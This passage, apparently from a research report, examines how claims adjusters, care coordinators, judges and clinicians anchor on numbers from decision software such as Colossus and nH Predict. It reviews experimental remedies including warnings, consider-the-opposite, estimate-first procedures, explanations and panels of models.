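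ISO had an interest in making Colossus look bad at limiting payouts, and regular updates to the tuning could also have reduced the savings. But if ISO is right, many adjusters had a figure of their own, or at least one that the claimant would accept, and chose their answers to produce it. Suppose the program's maximum for Elena's claim is $10,260, and the adjuster thinks $11,700 is fair. She changes an answer about the prognosis, runs the program again and gets a maximum of $11,700, which she pays. The final record shows perfect agreement between the adjuster and the software, even though her weight of advice, measured against the first result, is zero.

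High agreement between the software's values and the payments in an insurer's files can therefore mean either that the software determined the payment or that the adjuster determined the software's output. ISO's program recorded every calculation and could alert a supervisor if an adjuster ran eight or ten versions of a claim in search of a higher number. ISO offered this as a way to stop overpayment, but the log would also be valuable to researchers because it preserves the first number the adjuster saw.

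Software that read the medical records and chose the injuries itself would take this control away from adjusters. They could no longer enter misleading answers, but they also couldn't quietly correct a value they considered too low. They would have to override the number openly, so rules about approval and pay would matter more.

### The test that insurers could run

Changes in the software's tuning offer a way to measure anchoring in real claims, much as Maryland's faulty worksheets did for criminal sentences. New dollar values apply immediately to every claim that adjusters enter afterwards. Two people with the same whiplash could therefore get different recommendations if adjusters entered one claim just before a change and the other just after.

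If the average recommendation in a region falls by $1,000 over that weekend and average payments fall by $400, the anchoring index is 0.4. An insurer with 119 regions and roughly yearly updates would have hundreds of such comparisons. The examiners' data covered fourteen years of Allstate claims, but the agreement contains no such analysis.

The comparison would have to use claims from just before and just after the change, because insurers update the values as settlement trends change. It would also measure the number's total effect, including the effect of any rule or bonus that depends on it. At an insurer with the hammer approach, payments would fall because the permitted range had moved, even if every adjuster privately disagreed with the new values. Only an office that had no such rules, or that collected independent estimates from its adjusters, could attribute the shift to anchoring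 with any confidence.

### Deductions from the value of a written-off car

A similar dispute concerns cars too badly damaged to be worth repairing. The insurer owes the car's market value, which valuation software estimates from the advertised prices of similar cars. In American class actions, owners have alleged that some of these valuations subtracted a standard percentage, on the assumption that buyers negotiate a discount.

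If similar cars are listed at $20,000 and the deduction is 5 percent, the adjuster starts from $19,000. She may carefully check the car's mileage and condition and still leave the deduction alone, because it is part of the number she received. As with tuning, the legal question is whether the deduction reflects what buyers actually pay, and an adjuster can't answer that by inspecting the car.

### nH Predict and the length of care

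In health insurance, the most prominent case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth built it using records of about six million patients, according to Wendell Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that his insurer, a UnitedHealth affiliate, stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The lawsuit, which his family and another family filed in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors' judgment to cut off care. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended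 Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits the injuries and the denial of coverage but rejects nearly all the other allegations. The company maintains that the tool does not make coverage decisions, and has called it "a guide".

The reported instructions to staff are the most direct evidence on independent judgment. The health news site STAT reported that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the tool projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Potter adds that the target was for 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

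How strict such a target is depends on whether the company applied it to each patient or to a coordinator's average. One percent of a 20-day projection is less than five hours, so a target for each patient would not allow even one extra day. A target for the average would be looser. A coordinator with 50 patients and an average projection of 20 days could let one patient stay ten days longer than projected and still meet it, but that would use up her whole allowance unless other patients left early.

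If the report is accurate, a close match between the projection and the length of stay would be weak evidence of anchoring. A coordinator might believe that a patient needs 30 days but recommend 20 to meet the target. Other staff might come to regard 20 days as medically reasonable after seeing it on the screen. With the target in place, it would be impossible to tell whether staff were anchored or just complying.

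A widely repeated figure from the lawsuit, a "90 percent error rate", is also weaker evidence than it seems. It is the share of appealed denials that UnitedHealth or a reviewing body reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. If 10,000 patients had their care denied, about 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Reversals are also common across private Medicare plans, where Potter reports that patients who appealed in 2023 won more than 80 percent of the time.

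The court has not decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. The surviving claims concern UnitedHealth's contracts, which stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) required the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers intended it to replace physicians' decisions, but not the tool's source code or data. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the plaintiffs got at least part of what they wanted in six of seven categories.

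The case is still far from trial. In its May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to seek class certification and aimed to have the case ready for trial around December 6, 2027. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of September 1, the court extended one deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to October 14 and asked both sides to propose changes to other deadlines, so the later dates may also move. Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

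A third insurer, Cigna, is being sued over its PxDx system, which the complaint says let doctors deny claims in batches at about one per second. If that is true, the doctors had no time to form a judgment, so they did not adjust from an anchor. They would instead have shown automation bias, or just signed off on decisions the software had already made.

The documents in the UnitedHealth case could help separate the effect of nH Predict from the effect of the targets. The court ordered the company to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who recommend care. The records go back to November 2017, and UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019. The court cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the tool. The increase could have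 come from the projections, new instructions to staff, or both.

The years between 2019 and the reported 2023 target may be more informative. If staff already kept stays close to the projections in those years, without a comparable target, pressure to meet a target could not explain their adherence. If stays moved toward the projections only once staff had the target, the projection itself probably mattered less than the consequences of departing from it.

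## Do warnings, training and arguing the other side protect a reviewer?

Listing reasons why a number may be wrong is the best-supported mental technique against anchoring, but it can lead a reviewer to move away from good numbers as well as bad ones. Warnings have had mixed results. Large payments for accuracy have made people work longer without making them noticeably less anchored. Most of the experiments used lay participants, and only a few involved advice from a model.

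Ideally, a remedy would reduce reliance only on bad numbers. Suppose an adjuster expects two injured workers to be off work for 30 months each, and a model predicts 20 months for both. The first worker turns out to need 20 months and the second 30. If the adjuster moves 70 percent of the way toward the model, she estimates 23 months for each worker, and her errors are 3 and 7 months. If a warning makes her move only 40 percent of the way, she estimates 26 months, and her errors are 6 and 4 months. Her total error is 10 months either way. To reduce it, she would have to follow the model more closely for the first worker than for the second, so she needs some way to tell which prediction is more accurate.

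Experiments with random anchors can't show whether a remedy achieves this, because they contain no good numbers to follow.

### Telling people about anchoring

Warnings should help if people are anchored because they don't know a number can influence them. But people who know this still have to work out how far the number has moved them.

In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) tested seven versions of a warning in an experiment with 408 psychology students. Most of the students copied down an ID number, said whether it was higher or lower than the number of doctors in the local phone book, and then estimated the number of doctors. Some warnings explained only that a number in a person's head can affect later answers. Others added, correctly, that a large number raises estimates, and the most specific ones named the ID number as the likely cause. The timing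 also varied, from before students saw the ID number to after they had made a first estimate.

None of the warnings removed the effect. Students who saw no ID number estimated 219 doctors on average, and every warned group gave a significantly higher figure. No warned group differed significantly from the students who saw the ID number without a warning. Students who received the warning after a first estimate lowered their answers, but not by enough to remove the effect.

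One group of students received a false warning that large numbers make people's estimates too low. They estimated 641 doctors, versus 487 to 539 in the three groups that learned the true direction of the effect before comparing the ID number with the answer. The students seem to have adjusted in whichever direction the warning suggested. An adjuster who hears that claim software sets values too low might raise all of its values, including the correct ones.

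Many students also misjudged their own susceptibility. Those who said the ID number had no effect on them still estimated 365 doctors, well above the 219 estimated by students who had not seen one. Professional experience does not prevent anchoring either. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026), in *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*, report that even a street address influenced the numeric judgments of 563 judges.

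### Paying people to be accurate

Wilson and colleagues tested whether a reward for accuracy reduces anchoring, as it should if anchoring comes from laziness. They offered 58 students a dinner for two for the most accurate answer. Half competed on a question about the number of doctors, and the rest on an unrelated question about varieties of rice. The anchor influenced estimates of the number of doctors about equally in both groups. But students competing on the doctors question believed that the anchor had influenced them less than other people, while the rest believed that it had influenced them more.

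In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested a much larger reward than a dinner on 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Some could earn a bonus of 130 shillings and others 13,000 shillings (about $130), which was more than the median student's monthly income. The last digit of a student's phone number determined whether the anchor was about 20 or about 80. Students compared this anchor with a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and then estimated the quantity. An estimate within two units of the correct answer won the bonus.

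The large bonus made students spend about 40 percent longer on each question across all the reasoning tasks in the study, but it did not significantly reduce anchoring. A panel of 68 researchers and Harvard students had predicted that performance would improve by an average of 25 percent when the bonus rose from small to large. Enke and colleagues suggest that people often lack the right way of thinking about a problem, and that effort alone does not supply it.

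The students couldn't look up the answer, so trying harder couldn't help them much. An adjuster can open the medical reports, and a reward might at least persuade her to do that. But bonuses had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment, where people could check the AI's figures against a report.

### Warnings about the machine

Courts and regulators are more likely to warn reviewers about a model's limitations than about anchoring. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, allows judges to see a risk score only if written warnings come with it. In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested those warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. The participants considered fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

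According to a summary by Max Planck Law, a network of research institutes, the court's warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and their confidence in those estimates, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who did reoffend. Rewriting the warnings in plain language and adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference.

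The shift in the estimates matters more for software that recommends a prison term, because a judge setting a number of months could easily act on a small shift. But moving away from the machine's number did not make the judgments more accurate here, so it was not an improvement.

The researchers then strengthened the intervention with feedback, payment for correct answers and striking graphical warnings. Participants followed the machine less, but mainly when its advice was closer to the truth. This was worse than if they had become more cautious in general and discounted good and bad predictions alike.

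Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, report more favourable results from a simpler task. Students and online participants decided whether dark or light cells were more common in each picture, which determined whether a fictional patient was ill. An AI labelled every picture and mislabelled 10 of the 60, all with the same mix of colours. In the first experiment, some participants were told that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, the warning was only that AI can be biased and make mistakes.

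The table shows the percentage of the AI's ten mistakes that participants repeated. For people without the AI, it shows the percentage of the same kind of picture that they misclassified.

| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people, "20 percent wrong") | 13% | 29% | – |
| 2 (198 people, general warning) | 17% | 30% | – |
| 3 (243 people, general warning) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

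The third experiment repeated the second with an added comparison group. This time, the warning barely helped people while they were using the AI. Both groups with the AI did far worse on these pictures than people working alone. After the researchers switched the AI off, the warned group's error rate was no longer significantly higher than that of people who had never used it, so the warning may have had a delayed benefit.

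Vicente and Matute also recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. In the first experiment, participants in a third group learned that the AI was 80 percent correct, and they repeated 20 percent of its mistakes. This rate fell between those of the other two groups, but it was not statistically different from the rate in the group told that the AI was 20 percent wrong.

The warnings did not noticeably reduce the use of correct advice, but most pictures were so easy that people hardly needed advice. One harder type of picture provides a better test. In the third experiment, people working alone misclassified 13 percent of these pictures, while those given correct advice by the AI misclassified 5 percent if they had been warned and 3 percent if they had not. Warned participants therefore kept most of the benefit of good advice, because they could check each label against the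 picture. A judge has nothing comparable to check a recommended nine months against.

### Arguing against the number

Consider-the-opposite requires the reviewer to list reasons why the number may be wrong before she decides. If the selective accessibility theory is right, this search should bring to mind facts that don't fit the number as well as facts that do. The theory can also explain why the technique tends to reduce anchoring without removing it. The facts that fit the number remain easy to recall, and the reviewer may find only a few that count against it.

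Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested whether arguing the other side weakens an anchor. Their subjects were 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter arrived at each workplace in a ten-year-old Opel with a dent and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some experts that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 marks and told the others 5,000 marks, then asked whether that was too high or too low. He also told half of the experts that a friend disagreed with the price, and asked them for arguments against it. Finally, he asked every expert what the car was worth.

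| Price suggested | Average estimate without reasons | Average estimate after giving reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap between the groups | 1,043 | 347 |

Giving reasons reduced the anchoring index, which is the gap between the groups' estimates divided by the 2,200-mark gap between the suggested prices, from 0.47 to 0.16. The remaining gap in estimates could be due to chance, but with only 15 experts in each group, the study can't rule out that the anchor still had some influence.

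Mentioning the friend makes the result harder to interpret, because it gave the experts a second opinion as well as a task, and some may have responded to the opinion. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer consider a different objection, that a mechanic may be reluctant to contradict a potential customer until invited to. They reply that the technique also raised estimates after the low suggestion, when contradicting the customer meant valuing his car more highly, which would not offend him.

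A smaller gap between the groups also doesn't guarantee better estimates. An independent expert had valued the Opel at 3,300 marks if the owner sold it to a dealer and 4,500 if he bought it from one. Giving reasons brought both groups' averages closer to 3,300 marks, but it moved the average of the group given the high suggestion further from 4,500, from 937 marks too low to 1,370 too low.

### Which side is the opposite?

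A second experiment in the same paper shows why the technique can damage a good estimate. In it, 31 students estimated how likely two political events were, one of them the re-election of Chancellor Helmut Kohl. They first compared each probability with 20 or 80 percent, which they believed had been chosen at random. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some three that it would not, and the rest listed none.

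Arguments that the event would happen raised estimates, and arguments against it lowered them, whichever number the students had seen. The gap between the effects of the high and low numbers did not shrink significantly, so in this experiment the arguments shifted estimates without cancelling the anchor. If a program recommends twelve months and twelve is right, a judge who lists only reasons for a shorter term will probably go too low. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer acknowledge in a note that people may use the technique to correct for an influence that doesn't exist, making an accurate judgment less accurate.

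The reviewer also has to know which way to argue. The Opel experiment used one price above the normal range and one below it, so the direction was obvious. A competent model will usually recommend something plausible, and a judge who sees a recommended sentence of nine months could argue that it is too long or too short. Listing reasons on both sides would avoid biasing the judge in one direction, but the two lists might offset each other and leave the anchor's effect in place.

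Other tests have mostly supported the technique. In a 1999 study by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, which Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer describe, people compared the chance of a Republican winning the next presidential election with the last two digits of their Social Security number. Those who gave one reason against the number showed no significant anchoring. Galinsky and Mussweiler's first-offer experiments also support the technique, though their groups were small.

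In a larger test in 2020, Rosanna Nagtegaal and colleagues surveyed 1,221 public managers and employees in Britain. A brief consider-the-opposite exercise reduced anchoring, although its effect seemed to depend on the type of decision. This makes it less likely that the result with the Opel was a fluke. The technique could work even if the selective accessibility theory is wrong. If anchoring comes from insufficient adjustment, for example, a reason why the number is too high is also a reason to keep moving away from it. None of these experiments used a model's recommendation.

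### Training

Training could help where a single warning fails, because people can practise recognising an anchor and learn a specific response to it. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues published experiments in which people either played a training game or watched a video about common biases. One session reduced several biases, including anchoring, and part of the improvement lasted at least two months. The game, which gave players practice and personal feedback, worked better than the video at first.

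Those results are promising, but a lower score on a bias test does not show how a trained person would treat a reliable model. If training teaches people to distrust any number on the screen, they will be less anchored by a faulty recommendation but will also make worse use of a good one. An insurer could test this by giving trained and untrained adjusters a mix of accurate and faulty predictions of something measurable, such as time off work.

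Judges already receive training of this kind. Crusius, Schneider and colleagues report in *Prof. Dr. Birte Englich In memoriam* that Englich regularly taught judges and lawyers about biases in legal decisions, and that the German Academy for Judges gave her its prize for the best training of the year in 2007. The prize doesn't show whether the judges she taught were less influenced by anchors afterwards.

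Reviewers don't reliably learn how much to trust a model from seeing its results either. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi told participants how each bail case had turned out, but this feedback did not make them follow the machine's advice more. Judges who set prison terms don't get such feedback.

### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

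Reviewers who expect to explain how they reached a figure have a reason to examine both sides before settling on it. If they answer only for the result, they may look for the figure that is easiest to defend, which is often the recommended one.

A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and must not know what their audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience cares about how they reached the decision and not just how it turned out. Claims offices that compare each settlement with the software's range don't meet the second condition, because the adjuster knows which answer her manager prefers.

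A 1983 study cited by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found less anchoring among people who were more worried about being evaluated. They point out that its participants could calculate the right answer from the probabilities they had, which nobody can do for the number of doctors in a phone book. Accountability may therefore help an adjuster notice that the software has left out a fracture, but help her less in judging what a year of pain is worth.

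Accountability for results can even increase reliance on a model. Albright (2025) studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge. If a defendant she releases commits another crime, she can say that she followed the official advice, whether that advice was good or bad.

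An office that requires an explanation only when an adjuster departs from the software's recommendation creates a similar incentive to agree with it. Requiring reasons for agreement too, and checking a random sample of them, would at least make the two choices equally demanding, but an anchored adjuster could still give sincere reasons for agreeing.

### Responsibility for investigating

A reviewer who has to find out what happened may look for evidence more evenly than one who only has to approve a conclusion. Sabine Schmittat and Englich studied this among legal experts in a 2016 article. According to its title, responsibility reduced "confirmatory information processing", the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing view.

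Unlike a warning to be suspicious, an investigation can give a reviewer facts that distinguish a good recommended number from a bad one. An adjuster who has to telephone the physiotherapist may learn that the patient has recovered, which supports a low value, or that treatment has failed, which counts against one. But favouring one side of the evidence differs from being anchored by a number, and even a thorough investigator may not know how to convert her findings into dollars.

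### Ranking the remedies

The remedies below run from strongest to weakest evidence that they reduce anchoring or reliance on bad advice. Payment comes last because a large, well-designed experiment found no significant benefit.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Tested on professionals? | Tested with a model's advice? | Does it spare good numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Consider-the-opposite | Reduced the gap by two thirds among car experts, with later support from a large survey | Yes | No | Not reliably, since arguments push estimates whether or not the number is right |
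| 2. Training | Reduced anchoring, with some benefit after two months | Not in the main experiments | No | Unknown |
| 3. Warnings | No removal of anchoring, and mixed results for AI errors | No | Yes | Yes in an easy visual task, no in bail cases |
| 4. Accountability for reasoning and responsibility for investigating | Mostly indirect, from studies of how people handle evidence | Yes, for responsibility | No | Plausibly, where the reviewer can check the facts |
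| 5. Payment for accuracy | More time spent, but no significant reduction in anchoring | No | Yes, for catching AI errors | Unknown |

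## Does it help to change when and how the number is shown?

Under an estimate-first procedure, reviewers record their own estimate before they see the model's number. The number can't influence that initial estimate, but reviewers can still abandon it afterwards. In experiments, the procedure has usually made people less likely to follow advice, whether right or wrong, so it has done little for average accuracy. Changes to the display seem to help most when they give reviewers something they can check.

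### Recording an estimate first

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the procedure on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined the same 40 X-rays and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI put a red flag on every finding it rated at least 60 percent likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start, while the other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it.

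The radiologists who saw the flags immediately identified 71 percent of the flagged findings, compared with 65 percent in the estimate-first group. Comparing findings just above and just below the 60 percent cutoff better isolates the flag's effect, because the AI's confidence in both was almost equal. Radiologists who saw the flags immediately identified 48 percent of the findings just above the cutoff and only 20 percent of those just below it. The estimate-first group identified 40 and 25 percent, so the flag itself had much less influence on them.

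Whether this helped depended on whether the AI was right. The table shows the radiologists' accuracy on the findings that experts are least likely to disagree about.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flags shown at once | 96% | 62% |
| Estimate-first | 94% | 66% |

The AI was right far more often than wrong, so the estimate-first group gained nothing overall. That group was 90 percent accurate on all findings, compared with 91 percent for the other group and 94 percent for the AI alone. With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance.

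The estimate-first group took no longer per image, but it hardly used the AI. These radiologists made 10,560 diagnoses and changed 70 of them, which was 5 percent of those that disagreed with the AI. They called its help useful for 17 percent of images, compared with 36 percent in the other group. People may not want to reconsider a diagnosis they have just made.

Laypeople have behaved differently. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), 531 online workers estimated the chance that offenders would be rearrested within three years. About half saw a risk tool's estimate at once, and the others gave their own estimate first. Those who saw the tool's estimate at once ended up an average of 16.1 percentage points away from it. The estimate-first group started 18.8 points away but was only 13.3 points away after revising.

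Workers who saw the tool's estimate at once gave final answers further from it than those who made their own estimate first, so Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the workers did not anchor on the tool. But the difference between 18.8 and 16.1 suggests that seeing the number at once did move workers closer to it than having no number. The estimate-first group then got a second question, which may have prompted them to revise their answers. Asking for an estimate first preserved an uninfluenced judgment and led to more use of the tool, the opposite of what happened with the radiologists.

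Accuracy was nearly identical in the two groups, at 57.6 and 57.4 percent, but the estimate-first workers took 14.9 minutes to complete the cases, compared with 11.4 for the other group. In a similar earlier experiment, cited by Fogliato and colleagues, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that estimate-first participants predicted better.

The newest clinical trial also found little difference. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85 percent, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. Without the model, doctors scored 75 percent. However, the group that saw the analysis first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. These doctors spent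 631 seconds on a case, compared with 723 for those in the answer-first group who followed the instructions.

In both clinical studies, the model alone scored at least as well as the doctors or radiologists it assisted, so an independent estimate could do little to improve the average. An independent estimate should help more when the model is weak or the reviewer knows facts the model lacks.

### Abandoning a sound estimate

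Reviewers can still change an estimate after writing it down. In the doctors' trial, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted the model, but fell in 12.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) measured how often people give up a correct answer after seeing AI advice. Participants made a yes-or-no prediction, saw advice from one or more AI models, and then gave a final answer. When a participant's first answer was right and a single AI disagreed, the participant switched to the wrong answer 51 percent of the time when predicting incomes, 44 percent when predicting whether speed daters would want to meet again, and 27 percent when predicting reoffending.

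Recording an adjuster's first figure is still useful because it shows whether she changed it. If she writes down $16,000, sees the AI's recommendation of $12,000 and approves $12,000, her supervisor can ask what changed her mind.

### On request, after a delay or only when the gap is wide

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared having people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion with two lighter procedures. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, clicking a button, or waiting 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

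| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| On request, estimate-first or delayed | 57% | 27% |

The three procedures did not differ significantly. They cut the share of participants who followed the AI in choosing the wrong ingredient from 64 to 48 percent, but people without the AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that the procedures lowered accuracy somewhat when the AI was right. I estimate from the averages that participants chose correctly about 67 percent of the time in those cases, compared with 72 percent when the suggestion appeared immediately.

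When the AI was wrong, the benefit came mainly from participants who said they enjoy hard thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such procedures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations, particularly among those who enjoy hard thinking less. An office can't assume that a delay will make a bored reviewer think, because she may just wait.

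Another problem with showing the number on request is that some people never ask for it. In two rounds of Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, participants could use a four-character code to reveal an AI's advice. Of the 69 participants, 28 got the advice in neither round, 12 in one and 29 in both. If everyone had been equally inclined to get it, those numbers would have been about 17, 34 and 18. Showing the software's value on request in a claims office might similarly divide the staff into adjusters who always see it and adjusters who never do, so two people with the same injury could get different payments.

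A gentler change is to show the number after the evidence. In an online shopping experiment reported in *First Impressions* (2026), an AI's summary influenced people's ratings more when it came before the customer reviews than after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position. A court could hide the recommended sentence until the judge has opened the reports, which would take no extra time if she was going to read them anyway.

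The software could also show its number only when it differs widely from the reviewer's. If the adjuster's estimates of time off work have an error spread of 12 months, and the model's have a spread of 8 months and unrelated errors, the gap between their estimates has a spread of 14.4 months, the square root of 12² + 8². If the office shows her the model's number only when the gap exceeds 20 months, and errors follow a bell curve, she will see it in about one case in six. If she gave it the best weight, 0.69, in those cases, her overall error spread would fall from 12 months to 9.2. Seeing it in every case would cut the spread to 6.7, so showing her a sixth of the numbers would bring about half of the gain.

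The calculation leaves out how the adjuster would react. If no number appeared, she would infer that the model roughly agrees, which might make her too sure of a figure that she and the model both got wrong. If a number appeared, she might read it as a reprimand. She might also dismiss it, since *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgment, although clinicians in one study moved toward an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first. An office worried about this could send the file to a second adjuster who has seen neither figure.

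### Ranges, rounding and stated confidence

A range gives the reviewer no single number to copy, but either end can act as an anchor. Federal judges who stay within the guideline range choose its minimum more than half the time, so whoever sets the minimum still has a good deal of influence.

A range is useful if its width reflects the model's errors. If a model predicts 20 months off work and its errors have a standard deviation of 8 months, the range has to run from about 10 to 30 months to contain the true figure four times out of five. An adjuster who sees that range will understand that her own reading of the file matters. The ranges in Colossus usually had the same relative width, so an adjuster couldn't tell from them how uncertain a particular claim was.

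Counteroffers stay closer to exact prices than to round ones. Since rounding has no downside, a model with an error spread of 8 months should display "about 20 months" rather than "19.7".

Telling people how confident the model is has helped less than one might expect. Buçinca and colleagues tested one display that gave the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, and participants who saw it did no better than those who saw only the suggestion and explanation. The stated confidence also has to be accurate, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that confidence is harder to calculate reliably for language models than for older predictive models. It also isn't clear what "80 percent confident" would mean when the AI recommends a prison term or compensation for a year of pain.

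### Comparable cases without a recommendation

A program could list the sentences in six similar cases, such as 4, 6, 9, 9, 14 and 20 months, instead of recommending nine months. The judge would learn what other courts do and how much they disagree, and would have to work out which defendants most resemble hers. In the shopping experiment, the influence of reviews did not depend on when people read them. That is somewhat encouraging, but product reviews are a loose analogy for criminal cases.

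Past awards and sentences are anchors too, and the choice of cases matters as much as the choice of a number. An insurer that leaves jury verdicts out of the list will lower the awards the reviewer sees, just as leaving them out of the tuning lowers the software's values. The reviewer should therefore know how the program picks cases and be able to search for others.

### Explanations

An explanation can make a bad number more convincing, although people often expect it to expose the error. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people worked on visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37 percent of the time alone and 50 percent after seeing an AI's answer. An explanation then barely changed their accuracy, to 49 percent, but made them more confident.

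Cohen and colleagues then compared types of support. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on six questions out of ten. One set of questions had visual puzzles and the other had verbal logic problems from the American law school admission test. The table shows how often people corrected the AI when it was wrong and how often they agreed with it when it was right.

| | Corrected a wrong AI answer | Agreed with a right AI answer |
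|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, language model's explanation | 16% | 84% |
| Visual puzzles, stated probabilities | 38% | 76% |
| Logic problems, answer only | 28% | 63% |
| Logic problems, language model's explanation | 48% | 89% |
| Logic problems, stated probabilities | 35% | 55% |

The differences on the visual puzzles could be due to chance. On the logic problems, explanations clearly helped. People who saw them answered 72.5 percent correctly, compared with 48.5 percent for people who saw only the AI's answer and 60 percent for the AI itself. A likely reason is that people can check a verbal argument step by step, while a description of a visual pattern is hard to compare with the picture. This fits five studies with 731 people, cited in *AI Watchdog*, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

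*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested more detailed displays of advice from a model that was right 75 percent of the time. The displays changed how often people followed the advice but did not detectably improve their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode about 39 percent of the wrong advice and 28 percent of the right advice. Because the model was usually right, two thirds of all overrides were mistakes.

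Claim software could show that it based its figure on twelve physiotherapy visits and no fracture, which the adjuster can check against the medical reports in a minute. If it instead shows "persistent neck pain of this severity supports $8,000", she has nothing to check that against, and the sentence may only make $8,000 seem carefully reasoned.

### A second model, or a panel

Averaging several models reduces error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each of *n* models has an error spread *s*, and *r* is the correlation between any two models' errors, the average of their numbers has an error spread of

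s × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

For models that are each typically off by 8 months, this gives:

| Correlation of errors | One model | Three models | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 7.3 |

At a correlation of 0.8, no number of models could bring the spread below 7.2 months. Models trained on the same past settlements, or given the same lawyer's demand in the file, may well share most of their errors. Three such models will often agree, and a reviewer who treats them as three separate opinions will trust the number too much.

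Tsuchiya and Baba compared advice from one, three and five AIs. Each AI was 70 percent accurate, and the AIs were chosen so that their predictions varied. Participants made better decisions with three AIs than with one in two of the three tasks. In the income task, they were correct 73.7 percent of the time with three AIs and 70.6 percent with one. Five AIs gave no further benefit, and when the five split three to two, seeing their advice did not improve participants' accuracy.

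Agreement within the panel had a strong effect. The table covers panels of three and cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Majority right, participant switched: unanimous panel | Majority right, participant switched: one dissenter | Majority wrong, participant held firm: unanimous panel | Majority wrong, participant held firm: one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
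| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenter helped people keep correct answers but also led them to reject good advice. Panels usually agree on easier cases, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of dissent. Still, if a panel chosen for variety can lead people to abandon four in five correct answers, a panel of nearly identical members is a poor safeguard.

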